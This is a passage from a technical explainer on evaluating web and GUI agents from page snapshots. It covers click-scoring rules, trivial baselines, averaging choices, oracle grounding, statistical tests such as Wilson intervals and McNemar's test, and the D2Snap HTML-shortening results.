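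Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) use both kinds of rule in *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents*. Their grounding score counts a click as correct if it lands within 14% of the screen width of the annotated point. Their step success rate requires the click to fall inside the target's box, and also covers actions such as typing and scrolling. On AndroidControl, another set of recorded phone tasks, Gemini 3.6 Flash was slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 on grounding (60.8% to 60.5%) and further ahead on choosing the type of action (76.0% to 71.9%). But GPT-5.6 had the higher step success rate (59.8% to 57.3%). The stricter box rule may explain part of the reversal, though typing and scrolling errors could also contribute.

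A box can also be too strict when a click outside it has the same effect, as with the label beside a checkbox. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (*Right Click, Wrong Box*, 2026) count a click as correct if carrying it out produces the same result as clicking the annotated target. This correction raised scores by 0.2 to 1.8 points on ScreenSpot-v2, which tests whether models can locate elements from short instructions. The leading models score between 93% and 96%, and a new model typically improves on earlier ones by about a point, so the correction can be as large as the improvement between models. Repeating the test does not remove the error, because the same correct clicks are marked wrong every time.

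Frozen pages rule this method out, so D2Snap relies on its annotators to list the equivalent elements.

More accurate scoring doesn't necessarily improve training. When Yuan and colleagues trained a small model with credit for equivalent clicks, they found no stable gain over ordinary box scoring across three training runs and four test sets.

### What a trivial program would score

Any of these scores can look impressive even when a program that ignores the page would do nearly as well. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Ponder & Press* that always answering "click" gives an operation F1 of over 80% on every part of Multimodal-Mind2Web, a version of Mind2Web with screenshots. Every model in the table above scored lower, GPT-4 by about 20 points.

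Always answering "click" scores so well because most recorded steps are clicks, including hovers and Enter key presses that were converted to clicks. In the original experiments, models could reject every candidate element, which left no operation to compare and probably lowered their scores further. Wang, Zhang and colleagues left operation F1 out of their main results to avoid misleading readers.

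They also tested a program that always clicks the centre of the screen, using a language model to choose the other parts of each action. Its scores depended heavily on the test:

| Test | Measure | Score of the centre click |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal-Mind2Web | Element accuracy | 0.6–1.6% |
| OmniACT | Action score | 55.8–58.8 |
| OSWorld | Whole-task success | 0% |
| AndroidWorld | Whole-task success | 0% |

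OmniACT consists of screenshots and instructions from desktop programs and websites. Wang, Zhang and colleagues calculate the action score only over cases in which the model predicted the right sequence of actions, then subtract points for misplaced clicks. With GPT-4o choosing the actions, always clicking the centre of the screen lost 36.7 points, leaving 55.8. When the general image-reading model Qwen2-VL chose where to click, the score was 70.4, and with the researchers' own specialised model it was 84.8. Qwen2-VL's score is less than 15 points above the score for always clicking the centre, so it is not enough to show that the model usually clicks in the right place.

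OSWorld and AndroidWorld let the agent operate real software, so a click in the wrong place doesn't advance the task. The same program therefore completes no tasks there.

For a snapshot test, a tester should run at least two simple programs under the same scoring rule. One always selects the search box and its button, if the page has them, and the other selects random elements up to the size cap. On the government page, if the marked screenshot has 61 numbered boxes, a single random choice passes about 3% of the time, and six random choices pass about 20%, mostly by including link 22 or link 60. The difference shows how much of the leniency comes from allowing extra elements, though few models would answer at random.

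The random program can't determine the cap for each page, so the tester has to supply it or use a fixed number of elements. The program's score will also vary with the representation, because a page's HTML contains many more elements than its marked screenshot. Each representation therefore needs its own baseline.

### Averaging over pages or tasks

Two common methods combine the marks for each page into an overall score. Micro averaging gives every page the same weight. Macro averaging calculates the share of correct pages within each task and then averages those shares, so every task has the same weight.

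The choice can change which model comes first. In this invented example, one task has two pages and the other has eight.

| | Short task | Long task | Micro average | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 of 2 | 4 of 8 | 60% | 75% |
| Model B | 1 of 2 | 6 of 8 | 70% | 62.5% |

Model B gets more pages right, but model A has the higher average score across tasks. Both results are correct, but readers can't see that they disagree if a paper reports only one.

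Mind2Web uses macro averages for its step-level scores. A plain success rate over the 52 D2Snap pages is a micro average, so each page is worth 1.9 points. With a macro average over the 18 tasks, the page in a one-page task would be worth 5.6 points and each page in a six-page task would be worth 0.9.

Micro averaging suits a comparison of page representations, because the comparison is about how often a model finds the right elements on a page. Macro averaging is better when long tasks would otherwise dominate the score, but it gives heavy weight to the few pages from short tasks. If testers publish each page's result along with its task, readers can calculate both.

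## Separating the choice of action from finding the element

A page's score does not show whether a failure came from planning or from grounding. The two need different fixes. A clearer page representation may help a model find a button, but it does little for a model that has misunderstood the task.

### Letting people find the element

In oracle grounding, the model describes its intended action in words, and a person finds the matching element. The tester then scores the person's choice. If the step still fails, the cause cannot be poor grounding by the model.

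Zheng and colleagues ran this experiment in 2024 with SeeAct on saved Mind2Web pages. GPT-4V looked at a screenshot and wrote a description, such as moving the cursor over the "Find Your Truck" button and clicking it. The researchers then compared four ways of turning the description into an element:

- **Attributes:** GPT-4V states the element's type and text, and a program searches the DOM for a match.
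- **Marked screenshot:** GPT-4V gives the label of a box drawn on the image.
- **Text choices:** GPT-4V picks from a multiple-choice list of HTML elements.
- **Oracle:** a person identifies the element.

The table shows the step success rate, in percent, on 30 tasks from each of Mind2Web's three test splits.

| Grounding method | New tasks | New websites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 16.1 | 12.1 | 19.0 |
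| Marked screenshot | 20.3 | 13.9 | 23.7 |
| Text choices | 39.1 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| Oracle | 61.9 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

Oracle grounding, in which a person finds the element GPT-4V describes, raised the success rate by 20 to 32 points over the best automatic method, so GPT-4V often described the right action but couldn't identify the element. The gain was smaller on live websites.

The gap includes some errors that GPT-4V could not have avoided. A smaller model had already narrowed the text choices to 50 candidate elements and may have left out the correct one. A person working from the description could still find that element.

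The same problem affects the result for marked screenshots. Zheng and colleagues sampled 100 cases in which GPT-4V had described the right action but given the wrong label. In 54 of them, the element had no box or no label, and GPT-4V made up an answer when it should have replied "NA". In the other 46, it recognised the element inside its box but linked the box to the wrong label. The scaffold therefore partly caused more than half of these errors, because it had not marked the target element.

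Even with oracle grounding, 35% to 38% of steps failed. Some of these were valid actions that Mind2Web counts as failures because the recorded worker did not take them. Steps with the right element but the wrong operation or typed text account for 4.5 percentage points of the failure rate on new tasks, 4.5 on new websites, and 10.7 on new domains.

Oracle grounding also depends on how generously annotators read a description. If a page has three "Schedule" buttons and the model writes only "click Schedule", an annotator who knows the recorded answer may pick the right button for the model. To avoid this, the tester should hide the answer from annotators and let them reply that a description fits several elements.

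### Scoring each stage of an agent

Another way to locate failures is to keep the agent's own grounding and score its intermediate outputs. Röder and colleagues did this with an adapted version of SeeAct on the same 90 Mind2Web tasks, which contain 490 steps. Their agent splits each page into four sections. For each section, the model describes an action, then converts it into an element, an operation and a value, or answers "None" if the section contains nothing useful. The agent then picks one action from all the sections.

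| Stage | What has to be correct | Cases that count | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The described element | Those where the candidates include the recorded element | 70.2% |
| Grounding | Element, operation and value | Only the section with the recorded element | 62.9% |
| Final selection | The one action the agent submits | Every step, with all four sections | 48.8% |

The three percentages are not all calculated over the same group of steps. For example, final selection brings in the other three sections, each of which may offer a wrong action, so the drop from 62.9% to 48.8% does not mean that GPT-4o performed worse on the section with the right button.

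Planning and grounding cover similar cases, so their scores are easier to compare. GPT-4o scored 70.2 on planning and 62.9 on grounding, which suggests that it turned roughly nine in ten correct plans into the correct action.

Much of the loss at the end comes from a crude rule in the original SeeAct, which submits the first action that is not "None". If the right button is in the third section but the model proposes a plausible click in the first, the agent submits the wrong action. GPT-4o proposed an average of 1.93 actions per page. Having it compare the proposals and choose one raised the final score from 48.8% to 54.3%.

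Röder and colleagues tested six models and found a similar decline in all of them, which they attribute to the difficulty of web navigation itself. But all six ran in the same scaffold, which could equally have caused the pattern. A model that receives the whole page and gives a single answer doesn't go through the scaffold's selection stage, and a D2Snap-style test doesn't include one either.

A change that helps at one stage can hurt the final result. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a lettered text list of the candidate elements in each section, grounding improved to 69.6%, but the share of correct final actions under the original rule fell to 31.8%. GPT-4o tended to pick something from nearly every section, and the number of actions it proposed rose to 3.29 per page. Part of the increase may come from cutting the page into five sections instead of four for this version.

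Scoring a plan adds measurement error. Because the model describes its plan in ordinary language, Röder and colleagues trained a classifier to decide whether a description matched the recorded element. The classifier was right in 86.2% of test cases. With the lettered list, they could check the model's letter directly, which gave GPT-4o a planning score of 72.8%, while the classifier gave it 79.7% for the same condition. That difference of about seven points is as large as GPT-4o's drop between planning and grounding in the main experiment, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

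In *RealWebAssist*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) divide the work more simply, with one model for each job. They recorded ten people giving spoken instructions to a human assistant on real websites, then marked every correct region on the saved screenshots. A reasoning model turns each of the 1,885 instructions, such as "select the cheapest one", into an explicit description of what to click. GTA-1, a model trained to locate screen elements, then clicks the element described.

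GTA-1 alone got 61.5% of steps right. It got 76.7% right when OpenAI's o3 rewrote the instructions, and 67.1% when o4-mini did. Because GTA-1 stayed the same, the difference between o3 and o4-mini must come from the instructions they wrote. The written instruction also shows which model made a mistake. With o3 and GTA-1, 56.7% of errors were in the reasoning and 43.3% in the grounding. In one reasoning error, the user asked for the first of the tabs they had just opened, and o3 pointed to the first search result instead.

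This design works well for comparing reasoning models, but its results apply to a reasoning model combined with a separate model that finds the element. A single model that does both may make a different mix of errors.

### Naming the element in the instruction

A tester can also remove most of the planning by telling the model which element to find. ScreenSpot, a benchmark from 2024, does this with 1,272 short instructions for phone, desktop and web screens. Each instruction comes with a screenshot and names an element or its purpose, and the model has to click inside that element's box. ScreenSpot-V2 is a version with corrected labels.

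GPT-4V also did badly on this kind of test. *DRS-GUI* (2026) reports that it scored 20.2% on text and 11.8% on icons in ScreenSpot's desktop screens. Current models are far better. *GroundAnything* (2026), which presents a model for locating things in images, reports 95.6% on ScreenSpot-V2, and *Seg2Click* (2026) reports 94.1% for a model with nine billion parameters. SeeAct's large grounding gap is therefore evidence about the models of its time and should not be assumed to hold for current ones.

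Developers now usually report ScreenSpot-Pro scores because the older test leaves so little room for improvement. ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 tasks in 23 professional desktop programs, and its targets occupy less than 0.1% of the screen on average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 gives results with and without tools for cropping and processing the image. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results without tools. The table also includes scores for Gemini 3 Pro, from *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026), and for GPT-5.5 with repeated cropping, from *MHVF* (2026). All scores are percentages.

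| Model | Without tools | With cropping or other tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.7 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 79.3 | 93.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 87.9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 87.3 | 90.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7 | – |

Without tools, Claude Mythos 5 leads the earlier Claude Mythos Preview by 8 points, but with tools it trails by 2.3. Image size is a likely reason. Anthropic shrank the screenshots to at most 1,568 pixels on the longer side for Mythos Preview and 2,576 for Mythos 5. On a screenshot 5,120 pixels wide, an icon 40 pixels across would shrink to about 12 pixels for the older model and 20 for the newer one. Cropping lets a model see the icon in more detail, which would help the older model more. Some of Mythos 5's lead without tools may therefore come from the larger image rather than better grounding.

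Even this simple test is sensitive to the prompt. Anthropic found a few cases in which Mythos 5 was confused because the image dimensions in the prompt did not match those of the image file. Anthropic corrected the prompt and retested the earlier models.

Smaller models still struggle with small controls and icons. When *Seg2Click* enlarged its model from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 13.9 points on targets covering at most 0.01% of the screenshot, but by only 4.6 points on those covering more than 0.1%. The 8-billion-parameter model in *POINTS-GUI-G* found 88.7% of text targets in office programs and 62.3% of icons. An overall score can hide such differences, so a model may do worse on a snapshot dataset with many thin footer links than on ScreenSpot.

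An instruction that specifies one element can still require reasoning. "Click Save" gives the button's label, while "keep these changes" describes only what the button does. According to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026), UI-Vision, a benchmark of desktop programs, separates basic, functional and spatial descriptions. UI-Vision also tests action prediction as its own task. *GroundGUI* (2026) uses UI-Vision and four other grounding benchmarks, including both newer versions of ScreenSpot.

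When a leading model fails on an ordinary web page, high scores on these tests make poor planning the more likely cause. They can't establish the cause for any particular page, because ScreenSpot-Pro uses desktop programs and all these tests use screenshots. A model that clicks accurately on a screenshot may still write a faulty CSS selector.

### Both checks on one set of snapshots

A tester can answer that question by running the named-element and oracle checks on the same pages as the ordinary test. For the three-line drug checker, the conditions would be:

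| Condition | What happens | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The model receives the page and the task of checking Novolin N against Novolin R. | Planning and grounding |
| Named element | The model receives the page and an instruction to find the drug-name box and the "Add" button. | Mainly grounding |
| Oracle | A person finds the elements that the model described in the task condition. | Mainly planning |

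The oracle condition needs no new answers from the model, because D2Snap already requires a description of each element along with its location. A person can use the description to find the element, and should see the page but not the model's selector or the valid target sets. With four models and three representations, 52 pages would produce 624 answers, which would take a few days at most to check.

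The named-element condition needs new prompts that work for every representation. For example, "the blue button" is little help to a model reading HTML, and a model reading a screenshot can't see that an element has the id `add`. On the British government's page, the prompt must also specify either the link in the main list or the one in the footer. The scoring program should then accept only that link, because choosing another valid route would no longer follow the instruction.

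The choice of link affects the score because the footer link is much smaller. Builders can write a prompt for each route that exists in all representations and average the results. They can also add a few prompts for elements that are not on the page, where the correct answer is "none". These would catch a model that invents labels, as GPT-4V did.

Suppose a model reads marked screenshots of all 52 pages, with one named-element prompt per page. It passes 30 pages in the task condition, 39 in the oracle condition and 40 in the named-element condition. Planning and grounding seem about equally weak from these totals, but the totals do not show which remedy each page needs. The next table sorts the same invented results by page.

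| Task answer | Described plan | Finds the named element | Misses the named element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Right | 26 | 2 |
| Pass | Wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Fail | Right | 4 | 7 |
| Fail | Wrong | 9 | 2 |

The 26 pages in the top left are ordinary successes. On the 2 pages beside them, the model completed the step but could not find the named element. It may have chosen another valid element, such as the large link in the main list when the prompt named the footer link.

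In the 2 passes with a wrong plan, the model described one element and gave the number of another, which happened to be correct. An error in the oracle annotation would look the same, so a second person should check these descriptions.

The clearest grounding errors are the 7 failed pages where the model had the right plan but missed the element. A sharper image or a different representation might fix them. On 4 other pages, the model had the right plan and could find the element named in the prompt, but failed the task. It may have planned to use a different element, or the result may vary from run to run. Repeating the test would show how much of this is chance.

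On 9 pages, the model found the element when told what to look for but had planned a different action. Better box labels would not help there, although a representation that includes more of the page's content might. The model failed all three checks on the last 2 pages. It may lack both skills there, but a wrong annotation would also make every check fail, so the tester should verify the valid sets before attributing the failures to the model.

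If planning and grounding errors occurred independently, the model would pass about 75% × 77% = 58% of pages in the task condition, which matches its actual score of 30 out of 52. A much lower task score would suggest that the model plans or points less well when it has to do both in one answer.

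## Running a comparison and reading the differences

Schiepanski and Piël built their 52-page dataset to test whether a model can work as well from shortened HTML as from a marked screenshot. They gave GPT-4o every page in each representation and changed only the parts of the prompt that depend on the representation.

They set the model's temperature to 0, so it nearly always picks the most likely next token instead of choosing partly at random. They also ran each test three times and passed a page if at least two answers were correct.

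Running each page three times makes its result more reliable but doesn't make the sample larger, because answers about the same page aren't independent evidence. A majority vote also differs from the success rate of a single attempt. If a model gets a page right in 80% of attempts, it will pass a vote of three about 90% of the time. This difference matters little at temperature 0, because the three answers are usually the same.

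### Shortened HTML and the results

The shortening method, D2Snap, has separate settings for elements, attributes and text, each from 0 (least removal) to 1 (most). It reduces nesting by deleting container elements and moving their contents up a level. It drops every attribute that GPT-4o scored below a threshold for importance. In longer passages, it ranks sentences by how central they are to the text and deletes the lowest-ranked, but always keeps at least one. It never merges buttons, links or other usable elements, and it converts formatting such as headings into Markdown, a more compact notation. The reference setting, which is the main version in the results, uses 0.9 for elements, 0.3 for attributes and 0.6 for text.

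The table shows the results of the 2026 revision. The page counts follow from the published percentages.

| Representation | Pages passed (of 52) | Success rate | 95% interval | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked screenshot with its text list | 35 | 67.3% | 53.8–78.5% | 3,780 |
| Text list alone | 32 | 61.5% | 48.0–73.5% | 1,460 |
| Plain screenshot | 1 | 1.9% | 0.3–10.1% | 2,290 |
| Raw HTML | 22 | 42.3% | 29.9–55.8% | 139,780 |
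| D2Snap, reference setting | 38 | 73.1% | 59.7–83.2% | 21,130 |
| Flattened, full text | 24 | 46.2% | 33.3–59.5% | 5,240 |
| Flattened, shortened text | 22 | 42.3% | 29.9–55.8% | 4,690 |

The flattened versions set both elements and attributes to 1, which turns the page into Markdown text with bare buttons and links in it.

GPT-4o answered about 29% faster with shortened HTML than with the marked screenshot, even though the HTML used more than five times as many tokens. It was fastest with the text list alone, taking less than a third of the time it needed with the marked screenshot.

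### What changes along with the representation

Even with a fixed model and prompt template, some unintended differences remain.

The largest affects raw HTML, which on 22 pages exceeded GPT-4o's context window, the 128,000 tokens it can take in at once. If those pages all counted as failures, the model passed 22 of the 30 that fit, or 73%, the same rate as in the reference setting. Shortening may therefore have helped only by making long pages fit.

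The 30 pages that fit in the window are the shorter ones, which may be easier. A better comparison would use D2Snap's score on the same 30 pages. If D2Snap passed about 22 of them, the benefit came from fitting long pages into the window. If it passed 27, removing clutter probably helped as well.

Another solution is a model with a larger context window. About 95% of the raw pages are below 500,000 tokens, so nearly all would fit into a one-million-token window.

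The token counts are estimates based on file size, at four bytes per token. They also leave out an ID that Schiepanski and Piël added to every element to match elements before and after shortening. Each ID is about 16 characters long, so a shortened page with 1,000 remaining elements would be about 4,000 tokens longer than reported.

These IDs also make answering easier. The model has to give the shortest unique CSS selector, which is just the ID if the element has one. With shortened HTML, GPT-4o could therefore copy a number, much as it does with a marked screenshot. If the raw pages had no such IDs, the model had to write full selectors, which is harder regardless of page length.

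With plain screenshots, the score of one page in 52 reflects GPT-4o's accuracy with coordinates more than its understanding of the page. A scaling error like the one Han found would also produce a score near zero, but then the clicks would all miss by the same factor. Current models locate elements far more accurately, so this result is the most likely to change with a newer model.

Marked screenshots depend on the script that draws the numbered boxes. *the bitter lesson for web agents*, a blog post by the web-agent company Yutori, describes a citation button that the Browser Use script misses. The button is a generic text element with no role label, and the mouse pointer changes only on hover. Schiepanski and Piël modelled their marked screenshots on Browser Use. If a page's only valid target is a button like this, the model has no number to give and fails because of the script. D2Snap also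 has to recognise usable elements to protect them, so it might lose the same button.

Testers can remove one of these differences by giving each element the same number in every input format. If box 22 in the screenshot is also element 22 in the HTML, the model selects it with the same answer in both cases.

### The uncertainty of a single score

A score from 52 pages is an estimate of what the model would achieve on a much larger set of similar pages. The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals. For *n* pages and an observed success rate *p̂*, a 95% Wilson interval contains every true rate *p* that satisfies

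*|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)*

The interval contains all the rates that would make the observed score unsurprising. For the reference setting's score of 38 out of 52 pages, it runs from 59.7% to 83.2%.

A more familiar formula uses the observed rate under the square root, but it works badly near 0% and 100%. For the plain screenshot it gives an interval from −1.8% to 5.7%, although a success rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval is 0.3% to 10.1%.

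Each of these intervals covers a single representation, and Schiepanski and Piël warn against using them to compare two. Suppose one representation passes 32 pages and another passes the same 32 plus six more. Their intervals overlap widely, but the second representation does better on all six pages where the results differ. Chance would produce such a one-sided result only about 3% of the time.

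### Comparing two representations on the same pages

McNemar's test makes this comparison using only the discordant pages, those on which exactly one of the two representations passes.

Schiepanski and Piël report a p-value of 0.47 for the comparison between the reference setting and the marked screenshot. The following split is consistent with that p-value and the two published totals, and its four counts are inferred from them.

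| | Marked screenshot passes | Marked screenshot fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Shortened HTML passes** | 28 | 10 |
| **Shortened HTML fails** | 7 | 7 |

If *b* and *c* are the two discordant counts, the test statistic is

*χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (10 − 7)² / 17 = 0.53*

This corresponds to a p-value of 0.47. If neither representation were better, a difference at least this large would occur in about 47% of repeated experiments. The formula is approximate and can give p-values that are too low when counts are small. An exact calculation, which treats the 17 pages as fair coin tosses, gives 0.63. Either way, the three-page lead is no evidence that shortened HTML is better.

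The result is much clearer for the flattened page with its full text. The reference setting passed 14 more pages, and the reported p-value of 0.002 fits a split of 17 to 3.

Removing the image from the marked screenshot lowered the score by three pages. This gap is the same size as the one between shortened HTML and marked screenshots, but its p-value is lower, at 0.37, which fits a 7-to-4 split among the 11 results that differed. A three-page gap is slightly stronger evidence when 11 results differ than when 17 do.

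Schiepanski and Piël conclude from this comparison that images seem to add little. The evidence is weak, because their 95% interval for the effect of removing the image runs from −18.0 to +7.1 points. Even if images added 18 points, the test would fairly often miss the difference.

To show that two representations are about equally good, a tester should decide beforehand how large a difference would be acceptable, then check that the whole interval lies within that limit. For shortened HTML, Schiepanski and Piël rule out a deficit of more than 11 points compared with marked screenshots. A developer who wants to avoid sending images might accept that, but one trying to gain two or three points would learn little from it.

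The reported 95% interval for this comparison is −13.6 to +26.0 points. With a split of 10 to 7, the usual formula for paired results gives a narrower interval, about −10 to +21. The published interval may be wider because it accounts for similarities between pages from the same task.

### How many pages a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. To detect a difference *δ* with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, McNemar's test needs about

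*n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ²*

pages, where *d* is the share of pages that are discordant. In the comparison above, *d* is 17/52 and *δ* is 3/52, or 5.8 points, so the test needs about 770 pages.

The number of pages needed depends heavily on how often the results differ. When they differ on 11 of 52 pages, as in the comparison with and without images, about 500 pages would be enough to detect the same 5.8-point gap.

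At the higher rate of disagreement, a comparison on 52 pages can reliably detect only gaps of about 22 points or more. The D2Snap dataset is therefore large enough to show that flattening a page does serious harm, but too small to rank the better representations.

All these calculations assume the pages are independent, but the 52 pages come from only 18 tasks. If a model misunderstands a truck rental task on one page, it may make the same mistake on the next. Pages from one site also share a design, so if the marking script misses one menu, it may miss the others.

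A common correction divides the number of pages by the design effect, *1 + (m − 1)ρ*, where *m* is the average number of pages per task and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same task. For D2Snap, *m* is 2.9. Assuming *ρ* is 0.3, the design effect is 1.57 and the 52 pages are equivalent to about 33 independent ones. The required number of pages would rise from 770 to about 1,200. At 2.9 pages per task, this would take more than 400 tasks, but Online-Mind2Web has only 300.

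In a paired comparison, *ρ* should describe the differences between the two representations' scores, which may be less correlated than the scores. A hard task lowers both scores, so it has little effect on the difference. But if a site's HTML has unusually poor labels, shortened HTML may do worse on every page of a task on that site, so the differences can still be correlated.

Testers can avoid guessing *ρ* by resampling. The method is the same as for annotator agreement, except that they draw 18 whole tasks each time instead of 52 pages. The middle 95% of the recalculated differences gives an interval, though a rough one because there are only 18 tasks.

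Adding new tasks is therefore better than adding more pages from the same tasks. One page from each of 52 tasks would give more information about the average page than three pages from each of 18, though the pages would take longer to collect.

### Choosing a setting after seeing the results

The reference setting's 73% is probably a little too high, because Schiepanski and Piël chose that setting after seeing the results. They tested 15 combinations of settings. Of the four that tied for first place with 38 pages each, they picked the one with the fewest tokens.

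The choice among the four combinations did not depend on success, but they were already the top four of 15. Some of the combinations probably did well by luck that a fresh set of pages would not repeat. The nine combinations that use different values for the three settings, without flattening the page, passed 68.4% of pages on average, only one point more than the marked screenshot.

The usual remedy is to choose the setting on some tasks and test it on others. Splitting 18 tasks in half would leave only about 26 pages for the final test, so collecting new pages would be better. Either way, all pages from a task should stay in the same group. Otherwise the tester could choose a setting that suits one site and then test it on the same site.

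### Nesting and attributes in two versions of the paper

Schiepanski and Piël also tested which parts of the HTML the model needs. They started with all three settings at 0.3 and raised one at a time to 0.9.

| Setting raised to 0.9 | Pages passed | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 26,070 |
| Elements | 38 | 21,460 |
| Attributes | 35 | 12,220 |
| Text | 37 | 25,590 |

They conclude that D2Snap can remove nesting with almost no loss of success and that attributes contribute most to success. In this table, the conclusion about attributes is based on a drop of two successful pages.

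The other combinations provide better support. The four with an attribute threshold of 0.9 passed between 29 and 35 pages, while the five with a threshold of 0.3 passed 37 or 38. This may be partly because the 0.9 threshold removes the `class` attribute, which scores 0.77 and often contains descriptive names.

Whether nesting can be safely removed seems to depend on the attributes. With the attribute threshold at 0.9 and text at 0.3, raising the element setting from 0.3 to 0.6 reduced the number of passes from 35 to 29. With the attribute threshold at 0.3, even an element setting of 0.9 did not reduce passes. If a search box and its button have lost their descriptive attributes, the container around them may be the only sign that they belong together. The six-page drop could also be partly due to chance.

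The poor results for flattened pages are harder to interpret, because flattening removes almost all attributes as well as the nesting. In the three-line drug checker, the text box's label, "Drug name", appears only in its `placeholder` attribute. After flattening, the box would be something like `<input data-uid="2">`, and the model would have to guess its purpose from the surrounding text.

Schiepanski and Piël take the poor results for flattened pages as evidence that HTML helps the model recognise what is important. But the text list from the marked screenshot has no nesting either, and the model passed 32 pages with it, compared with 22 to 24 for flattened pages. The list normally includes a label for each element, so the lack of labels in the flattened pages may explain much of the difference. Setting elements to 1 while keeping the attribute threshold at 0.3 would test this directly,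 but the 15 combinations do not include it.

The first version of the study reached the opposite conclusion about nesting. Schiepanski (2025), in *DOM Downsampling for LLM-Based Web Agents*, a company blog post about that version, calls hierarchy the strongest of the three features. He also reports that the best setting beat marked screenshots by a significant margin. Several parts of the method changed between the versions:

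| | 2025 version | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Merging two nested elements | Keep the one with the higher importance score | Remove the inner one |
| Raw HTML | Cut off at about 8,000 tokens | 22 pages too long for the model |
| Near misses accepted in HTML | Parent, child or sibling | Parent |
| Order of the three settings | Elements, text, attributes | Elements, attributes, text |
| Flattened page | About level with marked screenshots | 21 to 25 points below |
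| Most useful part of the HTML | Nesting | Attributes |

Because the merging method changed, shortening a snapshot at the same setting can remove different information in the two versions. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o scored a `section` element at 0.90 and a plain `div` at 0.30, so merging the two kept the `section` even if it was the inner element. The 2026 version would remove the inner `section`.

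The revision also changes the order of the settings, which can mislead readers. In the 2025 version, ".9, .3, .6" means 0.3 for text and 0.6 for attributes, while in the revision it means the reverse. The old label is equivalent to ".9, .6, .3" in the revision, which passed 35 pages instead of 38.

The shortening method and the scoring rule both changed, so the published results don't show why the conclusion about nesting reversed. If the original answers still exist, a tester could check the effect of the scoring rule by scoring them under the stricter rule, without running the model again. Testing the effect of the new merging method would require new answers from the model.

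The most useful parts of the HTML may also vary from site to site. In *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) took successful agent runs, removed the pieces of the page that the agent had named as relevant, and tested whether it then failed. When it did, they narrowed those pieces down to a small group that the agent needed. Tags and attributes mattered more on WorkArena, a set of workplace software tasks, while the page's text mattered most on WebLinx, another web agent benchmark. The D2Snap finding that shortening text does little harm may therefore not hold for tasks that involve more reading.

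A program can also use these groups of necessary pieces to screen shortening methods without running a model, by checking how often each method keeps the whole group. On WorkArena, this took 48 minutes for all the methods and settings, compared with 232 hours for complete runs with one model. Agents also tended to complete more tasks with the methods that kept the necessary pieces more often. D2Snap was not among the methods, but the same check could narrow down its settings before a full test. The check would have to cover attributes as well as elements, because D2Snap is designed to keep every usable element even when it removes the label.

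### Newer models

GPT-4o is the only model in the D2Snap results, and it also supplied the attribute scores, so the shortened pages may suit it better than other models. Webfuse's evaluation command accepts a different provider and model. One run of the reference setting uses about 1.1 million input tokens by the paper's estimate, so repeating the test is practical.

The closest evidence from newer models comes from *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026), which compares HTML with accessibility trees on 330 WorkArena tasks. It measures whole tasks, so the agents did not all see the same pages. But the model pointed to elements by ID in both conditions, so the answer format was the same. The table gives some of the success rates, in percent.

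| Model | Accessibility tree | HTML |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 49.1 | 57.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 46.7 | 38.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 46.4 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.2 | 3.6 |

Stronger models did better with HTML, even though it took about eight times as many tokens, while most weaker models did worse. With HTML, gpt-oss-20b more often gave the ID of an element that did not exist. GPT-5.1 less often tried to click an element that another one blocked, perhaps because this HTML included styling that showed which elements were on top. The D2Snap results for GPT-4o therefore do not provide a general ranking of representations.

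Enomoto and colleagues also kept the HTML's content but replaced its tags with indentation. The success rate of gpt-oss-120b fell from 38.8% to 26.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 56.7% to 48.2%. These results support the idea that HTML tags themselves help a model. The flattened D2Snap pages cannot show this because they lose their attributes at the same time.

HTML's advantage came from a narrow range of tasks. For GPT-5.1 at high effort, filtering and sorting lists accounted for 15.5 points of the 17.5-point lead. The 330 tasks consist of ten variants of each of 33 types, so they have the same clustering problem as D2Snap's pages. If results within a type had a correlation of 0.3, the 330 tasks would provide about as much information as 89 independent ones.

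With GPT-5.1, HTML beat the accessibility tree by 17.5 points at high reasoning effort but by only 8.8 at low effort. A rerun of D2Snap on newer models would therefore have to compare representations at the same reasoning effort as well as on the same model. Testing two effort levels would show whether the best representation depends on effort.

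## What single-page results say about completing whole tasks

If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and a task takes eight steps, the simplest estimate of its chance of completing the task is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Small differences between page scores become large ones over a long task:

| Steps right | 4-step task | 8-step task | 16-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
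| 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% |

This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that a single mistake ruins the task. In practice, mistakes often cluster in the same tasks. If an agent gets 90% of steps right across many eight-step tasks, the share of tasks without a mistake can be anywhere from 20% to 90%. It is 20% if the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible, with one in each of the other tasks, and 90% if the agent gets every step wrong in 10% of tasks and makes no mistakes in the rest.

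An agent on a live site can also take another route or repair a mistake. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, GPT-4V detected a wrongly formatted phone number and generated a plan to correct it. If an agent repaired half its mistakes without further harm, its effective success rate per step would rise from 90% to 95%, and it would complete about 66% of eight-step tasks.

But a mistake can also take the agent to a page that wasn't in the test, where its accuracy may be much lower than 90%.

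### How errors build up

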